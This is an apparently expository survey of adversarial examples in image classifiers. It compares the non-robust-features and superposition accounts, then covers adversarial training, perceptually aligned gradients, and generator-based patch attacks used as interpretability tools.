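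Fixed relabelling prevents this. With two classes, a cat labelled "dog" would have a value of 0.9 after the perturbation, still clearly on the cat side. A network that learned from the visible feature would associate it with the wrong class and fail on normal images. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with fixed relabelling gave the correct label for 43.7 per cent of test images and the next label on the list for 16.2 per cent, so it had learned more from the perturbations than from the visible content. When Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment with perturbations from a robustly trained model, the figures were 5.8 and 65.5 per cent, so that network had mostly learned the shifted labels from the visible content.

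*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) interprets the result as distillation, in which a new network learns to copy an old network from the old network's labels. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the new network cannot be copying weights, because the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures. If it copies the old network's features instead, that supports their view, because features that were useless on natural images would produce a useless classifier.

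They also trained five architectures on the relabelled images. The better an architecture learned from these images, the more often the original perturbations fooled a normally trained network of that architecture. This is consistent with the idea that perturbations transfer between networks because the networks have learned the same non-robust features.

### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that a different search finds perturbations without this property. A standard attack that turns a dog into a plane may make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky, and a new network could learn from the blue. Nakkiran wanted perturbations without such hints. He trained ten more networks on the same data and minimised

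loss(attacked network, target class) + average loss(ten other networks, true class).

The perturbation must therefore fool one network while the other ten still give the right answer. Nakkiran then tested it on a newly trained network that was not used in the search, and repeated the fixed relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10. The last two columns of the table describe the network trained on the relabelled images.

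| Perturbation | Fools the attacked network | Gives a new network the same wrong answer | Correct labels after training | Shifted labels after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His perturbations fooled the network they were made for almost every time, but hardly ever fooled another. A new network trained on the perturbed images learned nothing useful about the target class from the perturbations. It learned to predict the shifted labels from the visible content, as one would expect if the perturbations had been random noise.

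However, the search also rewards changes that make the ten other networks more confident in the true class, so the perturbation may contain non-robust features of the dog along with whatever fools the attacked network. A new network would then learn to associate those features with the wrong label too. The experiment still shows that a perturbation can fool a network without containing any pattern that predicts the target class in the data.

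The results for the standard attacks also qualify the original finding. With the L-infinity attack, the new network gave shifted labels more often than correct ones, so it learned more from the visible content than from the perturbations. Whether a network learns more from the content or the perturbations evidently depends on the attack, and Nakkiran's L2 limit was five times that of Ilyas and colleagues.

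Nakkiran's second demonstration uses data with no faint patterns. Every image is all black or all white, apart from slight pixel noise, and one label in ten is wrong. A simple classifier based on overall brightness would withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale from −1 (black) to +1 (white). Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9 per cent of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to reverse its answer on almost every test image. The network was robust when he stopped training after one pass through the data, before it had memorised the wrong labels.

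Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results. They had meant only that many adversarial perturbations use real features, and that fixing a model's faults will not remove those. They added that Nakkiran's perturbations fit their own trend, since the perturbations do not transfer between models and a model trained on them does not learn to classify ordinary data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and uses "adversarial bugs" for perturbations that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights.

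Some adversarial perturbations carry features of the data and others do not. Both kinds come from the same sort of search under the same size limit, and both can look like noise, so their appearance does not distinguish them. Testing a perturbation on independently trained networks is more informative. If it fools none of them, it is probably specific to the attacked network and should not be presented as a feature of the data.

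Even the patterns that do teach a new network may help only with a narrow task, such as separating ten labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions their usefulness because the datasets used to demonstrate it take their features from supervised models, which learn from labelled examples.

### Three features in two dimensions

Nakkiran also considers the definition of a non-robust feature empty, because every dataset has features that meet it. For every robust feature, one can construct another that has the same value on all natural images but changes abruptly just outside them. In the same discussion, Gabriel Goh gave a related construction that adds a useful, robust feature to a useless one that is easy to change. The sum predicts the label, but an attacker can reverse that prediction by changing the useless part.

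Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge that their definition allows such mixtures but argue that mixtures cannot explain the relabelling result. An attack on a mixture would alter only the useless part, so the new network would associate the useful part with the wrong label and fail on normal images.

Superposition is one reason a network might contain such mixtures. A layer with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other. A network in superposition represents more than n features in that layer, so some of their directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines interference as the result of this overlap, where a later step that reads out one feature also picks up others that are active at the same time.

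A model can represent more features than it has dimensions because most features are absent from most inputs. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two features share a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while a linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

A small example shows how an attacker can exploit the overlap. Suppose a layer with two dimensions represents a beak by the direction (1, 0), stripes by (0, 1) and a wheel by (0.6, 0.8). The layer's activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. To read out a feature, the network takes the dot product of the activation and that feature's direction. The network then outputs the feature with the largest readout.

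| Strength of beak, stripes, wheel | Activation | Readout of beak, stripes, wheel | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0.6 | Beak |
| 0, 1, 0 | (0, 1) | 0, 1, 0.8 | Stripes |
| 0, 0, 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6, 0.8, 1 | Wheel |
| 1, 0.6, 0 | (1, 0.6) | 1, 0.6, 1.08 | Wheel |

The network is right whenever the picture contains a single feature. The last row shows a picture of a beak with stripes added. The stripes raise the wheel readout from 0.6 to 1.08, making it the largest, even though the picture contains no wheel and the beak is still its strongest feature.

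Adding stripes is also the most efficient way to produce this error. One unit of stripes raises the wheel readout relative to the beak readout by 0.8, while one unit of wheel raises it by only 0.4. The smallest L2 perturbation that reaches the boundary is (−0.17, 0.33, 0.17), so two thirds of its squared length falls on stripes. If the layer had three dimensions and stored the features at right angles, the smallest perturbation would be (−0.5, 0, 0.5). It would be about 1.7 times as long and would remove beak and add wheel, as a person would expect.

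With more features, the individual changes can be much smaller. Suppose the wheel direction has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 100 other features. Raising each of those by 0.05 raises the wheel readout by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5. A natural image would rarely contain all 100 at once, so this much interference may never have occurred in training. A perturbation made of 100 faint, unrelated features would probably look like noise.

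### Changing the amount of superposition

Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that attacks exploit interference between features. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea by checking whether changing superposition affects robustness, and then whether changing robustness affects superposition.

Gorton and Lewis's toy model compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and tries to reconstruct them. It has no classes, so they measured an attack's success by how much it increased the reconstruction error. They controlled superposition by varying how often features appeared in the data. When every feature is present in every input, the model stores few of them, but as features become rarer it stores more, and they overlap. They trained 30 models, with the share of features present ranging from 100 to 10 per cent, and attacked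 each with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input.

Models with more superposition were more vulnerable. With the attack method Elhage and colleagues had used, the correlation between vulnerability and the number of features per dimension was about 0.99. Under a gradient attack, however, vulnerability dropped at the point where models stored features in opposite pairs, so the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

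Making features rarer changes the inputs as well as the model, so this experiment does not completely isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that rarer features should, if anything, make a model harder to attack. If they are right, the effect is larger than the experiment shows.

To test the opposite direction, they trained the toy models on a mixture of normal and attacked inputs. These models were less vulnerable and stored fewer features per dimension. When they compared one model of each kind, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary model. The robustly trained models were often even less vulnerable than their level of superposition would predict, which is another sign that the arrangement of features matters.

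Nobody can yet control or directly measure the amount of superposition in a full image network. Gorton and Lewis therefore estimated it with sparse autoencoders, using ResNet18 networks that others had trained to withstand attacks of different strengths. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a layer's activations by combining a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and each direction is supposed to correspond to one feature. With the same number of active directions, the reconstructions were more accurate for the more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis conclude that these networks have less superposition, and say that they have no other explanation.

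One alternative explanation is that a robustly trained network may discard fine detail, which would make its activations simpler and easier to reconstruct, however much its features overlap. Autoencoder scores are also uncertain evidence in general. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values do almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

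In a last experiment, Gorton and Lewis counted how many dictionary features were active for 100,000 clean images and their attacked versions. An attack with many small steps raised the count by 12 to 39 per cent in the earlier layers and nearly tripled it in the last, from 126 to 351. This fits the superposition account, in which an attack works by activating many interfering features. But an attack that added many faint, useful patterns would also raise the count, and a simpler, single-step attack left the last layer's count almost unchanged, at 128.

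### Predicting an attack from the geometry

If interference causes the vulnerability, the arrangement of the features should determine which perturbation works best. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues derived that perturbation and tested the prediction in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026; first version October 2025).

Their synthetic task has k classes, each with its own group of input values. The correct class is the one whose group has the largest sum. The network compresses the input into m dimensions, where m is less than k, and computes a score for each class. Because the rule is known, the researchers could recompute the correct class after every attack. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct class.

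For a linear network, they prove that the best L2 perturbation for moving an input from class j to class k is proportional to

Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j),

where Wₑ is the matrix that compresses the input and w_j and w_k are the directions in which the network reads out the two classes. Each input value therefore changes in proportion to the overlap between its own direction and the difference between the two class directions. The perturbation in the beak example follows the same formula, which gives (−0.4, 0.8, 0.4) before scaling.

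The attacks that gradient search found were close to this prediction, with cosine similarities of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. For random directions, the similarity was about zero. The match mostly confirms the calculation, since gradient search on a linear network should find the best direction.

The controls are better evidence that superposition is the cause. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned to store the classes at right angles, and none of the 1,000 attacks at each size tested succeeded. When the researchers forced one class to stay at right angles to all the others, attacks between the remaining classes left that class's inputs unchanged.

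Superposition may also explain why attacks transfer. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting points and varied the correlations between inputs. When the inputs were independent, each network arranged its classes differently, and attacks on one network fooled another 5 per cent of the time. When pairs of inputs tended to occur together, 33 per cent of attacks transferred. When the correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks arranged the classes in almost the same way, and 98 per cent of attacks transferred.

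The researchers then tested vision transformers trained on four sets of small photographs, with a narrow layer inserted just before the class scores. In one example, a perturbation that changed "truck" to "car" also pushed the network away from "horse" and towards "ship". For each attack, they used the overlap between class directions to predict how the perturbation would affect every class except the original and the target, then compared the predictions with the actual effects. The table gives the average correlation between the two.

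| Dataset | One dimension per five classes | One dimension per two classes | One dimension per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| STL-10 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The high correlations partly follow from the arithmetic of the last layer. With ten classes in two dimensions, almost any change that favours "car" over "truck" also has to move the other eight scores, in proportions that the class directions largely determine. These correlations do not explain why a faint change to the pixels can move the activation so far.

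Attacks still work on the networks in the column for one dimension per class, even though their classes hardly need to overlap. According to the first version of the paper, an L-infinity attack of size 0.05 reduced the accuracy of CIFAR-10 transformers to 4.9 per cent of its normal level with two dimensions and to 10.5 per cent with ten. Interference between classes in the last layer therefore accounts for only a small part of the vulnerability to attacks of that size. Interference between features in earlier layers may account for more, but measuring it would require knowing what those features are.

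Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. The first version of their paper includes a network that adds two whole numbers modulo 113, returning the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The network represents the numbers as sine and cosine waves of about seven frequencies and stores these at right angles. Attacks on it still succeeded, using combinations of the same frequencies. These perturbations did reveal how the network worked, even though they looked nothing like numbers.

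### Which observations separate the accounts

The two accounts lead to different conclusions from the same perturbation. If the noise that changes the network's answer from "beak" to "wheel" is a non-robust feature, then photographs of wheels contain it too, and the researcher has learned something about the data. If the noise exploits interference, it may contain only stripes. A researcher who managed to identify the stripes could correctly conclude that adding them makes this network answer "wheel", but not that wheels tend to have stripes or that the network uses stripes to recognise real wheels.

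Both accounts can explain why a perturbation transfers to other networks, so transfer does not distinguish between them. Shared patterns in the data would cause transfer, but so would a shared arrangement of features, as in the networks of Stevinson and colleagues, where attacks transferred 98 per cent of the time. Failure to transfer is more informative because it suggests that the perturbation is specific to one network. Superposition can also explain that case if the network has arranged its features in an unusual way.

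The relabelling experiment favours non-robust features, but not decisively. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a new network can learn from relabelled images because the perturbations contain interfering combinations of features that are useful in themselves. In the small example, the new network would be trained on pictures of beaks with added stripes, labelled "wheel", and might learn that stripes indicate a wheel. If it stores the three features in the same arrangement as the first network, a genuine wheel produces a stripes readout of 0.8, so the false rule would often give the right answer. This explanation requires the new network to develop a similar arrangement while learning from mislabelled pictures, and none of their experiments tests whether it does.

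Two other kinds of observation distinguish the accounts better. The first comes from changing the number of dimensions while keeping the data the same. In the synthetic task, extra dimensions removed the vulnerability completely, which would not happen if it came only from patterns in the data. So far, this test is possible only in small models and in single layers of larger ones.

The other approach is to look for the pattern in models without a hidden layer. A linear classifier has no intermediate features to pack together, so superposition in a hidden layer cannot cause the pattern there. Goodfellow and colleagues easily fooled a linear classifier that separated handwritten 3s from 7s. Goh measured the usefulness and robustness of linear features on real image data, and Engstrom and colleagues regard the results as further confirmation that useful, non-robust features exist.

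The accounts are also compatible, since a network can learn a faint pattern from the data and store it in a direction that overlaps with others. They disagree about what makes the pattern fragile. Ilyas and colleagues attribute a feature's fragility to how it varies in the data relative to the size of change the attacker may make. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with those that decide the answer. To test this, one could find a pattern that predicts the label in natural photographs, train several networks that store it differently, and measure how large a change in the pattern each network tolerates.

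## Perturbations of robustly trained models

An ordinary classifier responds to patterns too faint for people to see, so adversarial perturbations of its inputs usually look like noise. Adversarial training suppresses those responses, and perturbations computed for the resulting models often resemble the class the attacker chose. These perturbations are much easier to interpret, but they may explain only the model they came from. Some researchers have therefore tried to get equally clear perturbations from ordinary models by changing how they search for the perturbations instead of how they train the model.

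### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training places one optimisation inside another:

minimise over the weights: average over training images of [maximum of loss(x + δ), subject to size(δ) ≤ ε]

The inner search is the budget form of the attack. For each batch of images, the training program finds perturbations that raise the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, which keep their correct labels. Because each adjustment changes the model, the next batch needs a new attack, and training takes several times as long as ordinary training.

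A linear model shows why robust training removes directions in which tiny changes alter the answer. Suppose an input is shifted towards the correct class by η on average. A weight of w on that input adds wη to the correct class's average score, but an attacker who can move every input by ε can subtract wε. If η is smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract more than the weight adds, so training pushes the weight towards zero.

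*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which adversarial training changes which inputs a classifier uses. One input matches the label (+1 or −1) 95 per cent of the time. Many others are only weakly related to it, like the single pixels in the earlier example of cats and dogs. Together, the weak inputs identify the label more than 99 per cent of the time, so ordinary training uses them, but a small change to every input then cuts accuracy to below 1 per cent. Adversarial training produces a classifier that uses the strong input and is right 95 per cent of the time, with or without the attack. In this example, any classifier that is 99 per cent accurate on normal inputs is at most 19 per cent accurate under attack.

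Adversarial training is less complete in real networks. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list four strong ImageNet models trained against changes of up to 4 brightness steps out of 255. The models classify 71.0 to 79.7 per cent of normal images correctly, but 42.2 to 62.3 per cent under a standard set of attacks of that size.

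### Perturbations that resemble the target

Tsipras and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a reduced ImageNet. The ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise, but those of the adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible features, even with no blurring or smoothing applied. The researchers then attacked both kinds of network, allowing much larger perturbations than in adversarial training. Attacks on the ordinary networks produced noisy versions of the original picture, while attacks on the adversarially trained networks produced pictures that could often pass for members of another class.

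These changes are large. In a similar experiment in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) allowed perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 40, with pixel values between 0 and 1. For a 224 × 224 image, that is a typical change of about 26 brightness steps per value, compared with two steps in the relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues. An ordinary network attacked with the same limit still gave a grainy picture, so size alone does not explain the result. But a perturbation this large is no longer the smallest change that flips the answer. Like other targeted perturbations, it shows what the model accepts as evidence for the target class, not why the model gave its original answer.

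### When gradients match what people see

Kaur and colleagues tested whether only adversarial training produces recognisable perturbations. They used randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its scores over many noisy copies of the image. Their ResNet-50 was trained on images with random noise, without adversarial perturbations, and its large perturbations also resembled the target class.

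The gradient of a smoothed network is an average over noisy copies of the input, as in SmoothGrad. This averaging would change nothing for a linear model, so the effect must depend on the network's non-linearity and on its training with noise. The search tended to produce a single object when the noise was heavy and to scatter parts of the object across the image when it was light. Even the better images often lacked overall coherence. For example, one showed a solar dish made of several overlapping dishes.

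Conversely, when Ganz, Kawar and Elad trained classifiers directly to have gradients that look meaningful to people, the classifiers became more robust (*Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, 2022).

But more robustness is not always better. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compares gradients with independent estimates of the direction in which an image becomes more typical of real data. The match improved with robustness up to an intermediate level and then declined. The paper suggests that the best models resist changes that lead away from natural images but still respond to changes that lead from one natural image to another, while excessively robust models resist both. This fits the reasoning of Elliott and colleagues, who penalised amplified changes because they expected such changes to lead away from natural images.

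The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that most early claims about human perception rested on researchers looking at pictures. Experiments with participants have since partly supported these claims. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), small perturbations designed using a robustly trained model strongly disrupted people's judgments of what a picture showed, while those designed using an ordinary model had very little effect.

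Reznik and colleagues instead used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that each led two robustly trained classifiers to choose different labels, then asked 60 people to pick between those two labels. Each classifier agreed with people about half the time (48.6 to 51.3 per cent), but the average had to be close to 50 per cent because every response agrees with exactly one classifier of the pair. The results for 17 other robust models, which were not used to make the pictures, are more informative. These models agreed with participants 67.3 per cent of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. A perturbation that looks like a lion therefore shows that the model has learned something lion-like, but the model may still place the boundary between lions and retrievers differently from people.

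### Sparse gradients are not compact regions

Saliency maps of adversarially trained models also tend to have fewer bright pixels. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the norm that limits the attacker during training.

Suppose the scores of two models have the gradients (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2). Both gradients have a Euclidean length of 4, so an attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 can lower either score by 2. An L-infinity attacker, who can move every input by up to 0.5, can lower the first score by 2 and the second by 4, because the damage depends on the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Training against an L-infinity attacker therefore acts like an L1 penalty on the gradient, which favours a few large entries over many small ones, while training against an L2 attacker favours neither.

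Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and two classes. As the data and the hidden layer grow and the attacker's budget shrinks at a suitable rate, the trained networks approach a classifier with the lowest possible loss. Among all such classifiers, it is one that minimises

average L1 norm of the gradient + α × complexity of the network,

where α reflects the relative strength of the usual penalty on large weights. The proof concerns a close variant of adversarial training and does not cover deep networks.

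They illustrated the mechanism with points on a plane. The labels inside a central square were random, so the data did not favour any boundary there. Ordinary training produced a ragged boundary. Training against L-infinity attacks produced boundaries parallel to the axes, where the gradient has only one non-zero entry, and training against L2 attacks produced roughly diagonal ones.

The effect also appeared in deep networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where larger L-infinity budgets in training gave sparser gradients. L2 training on CIFAR-10 did not make gradients sparser, which supports the explanation. But the entries were mostly close to zero rather than exactly zero, and the effect can be modest. For a two-layer network that separates frogs from ships, adversarial training raised a standard sparsity score from 0.12 to 0.20. The score is 0 when all entries have equal magnitude and 1 when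 only one is non-zero. A gradient of Gaussian noise with as many entries would score about 0.21.

Shuffling the pixels would leave all these scores unchanged, so a sparse gradient need not be spatially compact. Its large entries may lie along thin edges all over the picture. An L-infinity attack on such a model will still change nearly every pixel, since even a tiny gradient entry has a sign.

Roberts and Tsiligkaridis (2021), in *Controllably Sparse Perturbations of Robust Classifiers for Explaining Predictions*, found that the L2 and L-infinity perturbations of a robustly trained ResNet-50 were meaningful but spread over the whole image. To concentrate the perturbations, they limited the sum of the changes and let each step alter only the values with the largest gradients.

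The choice of norm also affects the explanation, even when every picture is recognisable. Starting from random noise and targeting the white shark class, the concentrated search produced a fin and a black-and-white body, while the L2 search seemed to add a diving cage. For a mushroom, the concentrated search produced caps and stems, while the L2 search produced mostly the texture of gills. Someone who saw only the pictures from the concentrated search would have missed the possible link between sharks and cages.

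### Clear pictures from ordinary models

Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020), in *Attack to Explain Deep Representation*, argue that ordinary models also contain recognisable features, but that the usual attacks don't reveal them. A perturbation made for one image reflects the peculiarities of that image. Universal perturbations have more regular patterns, but they push images towards arbitrary classes. Jalwana and colleagues therefore searched for one perturbation that moves many different images to the same target class.

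They took 256 random ImageNet photographs, none from the target class, and chose one as a "seed". The search repeats these steps:

1. Add the current perturbation to the seed and 31 of the other images.
2. Compute the gradient towards the target class for each image and combine them, giving the seed about as much influence as all the others together.
3. Use running averages of this gradient and of its square to choose a step.
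4. Try the step in both directions and keep the one that gives the higher average probability of the target.
5. Shrink the perturbation if its Euclidean length exceeds 10.

The search first runs until the average probability of the target reaches 0.8. A refinement stage then feeds the perturbation itself through the network's convolutional layers as the input image and averages the resulting activations into a coarse map. The program multiplies the perturbation by 5 where the map is above an automatic threshold and sets it to zero elsewhere. The search then resumes, with another refinement every 50 steps, up to 300 steps.

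The final patterns for VGG-16 contain shapes people can connect with the target class, and the method gave similar results on three other networks. Different seeds produced different pictures of the same class.

The refinement largely determines where the shapes appear. It erases everything outside the regions that activate the late layers, which partly explains why a shape stands alone on an empty background. A region that is slightly stronger at the first refinement may also keep its advantage, as happens with the first pixels that GSE changes. But the refinement's coarse mask only amplifies or erases, so it cannot produce lines and textures, which must come from the classifier's gradients.

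Some direct evidence supports this division. In the paper's example for the class "nail", patterns are visible before refinement, and refinement makes them clearer. Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2021), in *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks*, later ran a related attack with no refinement and no limit on the perturbation's size, until one perturbation changed the label of every test image in a class. Recognisable features of the target appeared repeatedly across the perturbation, and new runs produced the same features in different arrangements.

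Neither paper measures how much the refinement contributes. A useful control would be to take the mask from an untrained network, or move it to a random position, and have people guess the class from the result. The researchers also set the 0.8 threshold partly by how clear the pictures looked, which favours recognisable results.

Jalwana and colleagues conclude that their pictures weaken the case for a mismatch between ordinary models and human perception. The pictures show that ordinary models respond to some features that people recognise, but not that these features determine the model's answer for a particular photograph, where a much fainter and unrecognisable change can be enough to change it. As with patches optimised over many backgrounds, the search also favours features that work everywhere and discards the rest of what the model responds to.

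### Several resolutions at once

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, changed the model without adversarial training by giving the classifier a stack of copies of the image at several resolutions, each with small random shifts and noise. The classifier also combines predictions from intermediate layers, because an attack that changes the final layer's prediction from "dog" to "car" often leaves mostly dog-like features in the earlier layers. A successful perturbation has to work on all the copies and layers together. Fine noise disappears when the image shrinks, so the perturbation has to use larger shapes, which makes it recognisable.

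They reported high robustness using a small fraction of the usual compute. Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) then showed in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that attacks designed for this model defeat most of that robustness. The recognisable perturbations may therefore only be the ones a standard search finds first, and they don't show that the noise-like ones are gone.

The preference for large shapes is part of the classifier here, unlike in the method of Jalwana and colleagues, so the picture describes the classifier itself. If a researcher instead adds the resolutions to the search and attacks an unchanged model, the preference comes from the search, and the model may still respond to patterns that the search avoids.

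### Which model the picture explains

The main objection to explaining a model through a robustly trained counterpart is that the two may use different evidence. In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, the robust classifier uses the one strong input, while the ordinary classifier can reach almost perfect accuracy without it. A clear and correct explanation of the robust classifier would therefore be wrong about the ordinary one. The same could happen with real photographs if the ordinary model uses non-robust features, which adversarial training is meant to remove.

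This objection does not apply if the robust model is the one in use. Roberts and Tsiligkaridis (2020), in *Ultrasound Diagnosis of COVID-19*, recommend using robust models for medical images. They trained networks on 3,119 frames from 195 lung ultrasound videos of patients with COVID-19, patients with bacterial pneumonia and healthy people. The table gives the average accuracy for each diagnosis on unperturbed images.

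| Diagnosis | VGG16, ordinary | VGG16, robust | ResNet18, ordinary | ResNet18, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 86.0% | 81.5% | 82.6% | 78.1% |
| Bacterial pneumonia | 95.1% | 93.6% | 93.9% | 94.0% |
| Healthy | 86.5% | 83.1% | 86.4% | 81.1% |

For each image, the researchers searched for one small perturbation that strengthens a given diagnosis and another that weakens it. The robust models' perturbations were generally more focused, and some added or removed the pocket-like shapes common in pneumonia. The ordinary models' perturbations were mostly diffuse, although on one pneumonia image the perturbations for both kinds of model concentrated on the pockets. The researchers judged this themselves from a few examples and left feedback from radiologists to future work.

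For COVID-19, the robust models were about 4.5 percentage points less accurate. That is a large loss to accept for a readable explanation, especially one that no doctor has tested. Adversarial training also assumes that changes within the perturbation budget never matter, which may be wrong in medicine. Roberts and Tsiligkaridis acknowledge that a model trained to ignore large perturbations may miss small but medically relevant features.

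Training with a smaller perturbation budget could reduce the loss of accuracy. Lunk and colleagues found that light adversarial training made gradients sparser while accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training. But in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, models trained with an L2 budget of 1 matched human perception less well than those trained with a budget of 3. The most accurate robust model may therefore not be the easiest to interpret.

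When an ordinary model has to stay in use, a robust counterpart can still suggest what to test. In one of the 2021 examples, Roberts and Tsiligkaridis's network failed to recognise a mosque, and the perturbation that corrected the error added something like a minaret. They suspected that most mosques in the training data have minarets. One could test whether the ordinary model also depends on minarets by pasting a photographed one into pictures of other domed buildings and by covering the minarets in pictures of mosques.

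## A bee, a traffic light and a fly: testing an explanation with natural objects

The minaret test would start with a picture produced by a search, turn it into a claim about an object, and check the claim on photographs. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) ran tests of this kind on a ResNet50, an ordinary ImageNet classifier, in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*. They call these tests copy/paste attacks, because the researcher pastes one natural picture into another to try to cause a particular wrong answer.

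### Drawing the patch with an image generator

Brown and colleagues made their adversarial patches by searching over pixels. This can produce any pattern, and people find most of the results hard to describe. Casper and colleagues instead used BigGAN, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a realistic picture. Their search keeps BigGAN's weights fixed and changes the values in one hidden layer, which later layers turn into shapes and surfaces, so each step alters something BigGAN can draw. The most successful version produces a square patch that covers a sixteenth of the image.

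The search minimises the following loss, averaged over many source images, positions and distortions of the patch p:

attack loss + λ₁ × roughness(p) + λ₂ × fakeness(p) + λ₃ × uncertainty(p) − λ₄ × target loss(p)

- The **attack loss** is low when the attacked network gives the patched image the target label.
- **Roughness** adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalises fine noise.
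- **Fakeness** comes from BigGAN's discriminator, a network trained to tell generated pictures from real ones. It is high when the patch looks generated.
- **Uncertainty** is the entropy of a second classifier's output for the patch alone. It is low when the patch clearly resembles one class, whichever that is.
- The **target loss** is high when the second classifier does not see the target class in the patch. The minus sign rewards this.

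The last three terms disguise the patch. A researcher would learn little from a patch that looks like a fly and makes the network classify the image as a fly, but one that looks like something else may reveal a mistake. For the second classifier, the researchers used robustly trained models, whose classifications are closer to a person's judgment of what a picture resembles.

A patch disguised as one object sometimes still resembles the class it is meant to produce. One patch meant to produce the label "pufferfish" looked like a crane, but its colours and markings also suggested a pufferfish. When the patch shrinks to fit into a photograph, the crane may become harder to recognise while the markings remain.

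Casper and colleagues compared seven versions of the search, with 250 successfully disguised patches for each. The version that searched over pixels without the disguise terms was the least effective at fooling the network. This result reflects the search more than the network, since every picture the generator can draw is also a possible pixel patch, and so the pixel search could have found the generator's patches but did not.

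The pixel patch meant to turn "bee" into "fly" is a fine, busy pattern with no coherent objects. The generated patch for the same task shows coloured circles, which are easy to describe and suggest that the network would classify a bee near colourful balls as a fly.

### Coloured circles or hidden motifs

Something in the patch other than the circles may be fooling the network. Casper and colleagues ask whether such patches work "because of their interpretable qualities" or "because of hidden motifs". A hidden motif is a pattern in the patch that affects the network but that a person doesn't notice or wouldn't mention, such as a faint texture inside the circles. If a hidden motif fools the network, "coloured circles" is an accurate description of the patch but the wrong explanation of why it works.

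A realistic generator does not rule out adversarial perturbations. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the gradient of an ordinary classifier steers a diffusion model, the picture looks almost the same as the one the model would have produced without steering, yet the classifier gives it the target label. The difference between the two pictures amounts to a small adversarial perturbation.

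When Collins and colleagues averaged the classifier's scores over several transformed copies of the picture, visible features of the target class became more common. The same happened in patches optimised over many backgrounds. Casper and colleagues also distorted their patches during the search, so the patches are unlikely to contain the most fragile hidden patterns, but they could still contain coarser ones.

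NatADiff also uses a text prompt to make the diffusion model draw the true class and the target class together. When the attacked model was a ResNet-50 and the targets were random, other networks misclassified 37 to 60 per cent of NatADiff's pictures, compared with 26 to 35 per cent for plain steering. Visible features therefore seem to transfer between networks better than faint ones, although classifiers may misclassify some generated pictures even without an attack. But because the prompt includes the target class, that class's presence in the picture is not evidence of what the classifier responds to.

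### Pasting in a traffic light

To separate the circles from possible hidden motifs, Casper and colleagues replaced the patch with a photograph:

1. Choose a source class and a target class, such as "bee" and "fly".
2. Generate patches that turn pictures of the source class into the target class.
3. Look through the patches for a motif that resembles a natural object.
4. Paste a photograph of that object into pictures of the source class and record the network's answer.

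No optimiser has altered the photograph, so it cannot contain a pattern designed for this network. If it still causes the predicted mistake, the motif the person saw probably contributes to the effect. In the paper's main example, the coloured circles suggested a traffic light, and pasting in a photograph of one changed the network's output from "bee" at 55 per cent confidence to "fly" at 97 per cent.

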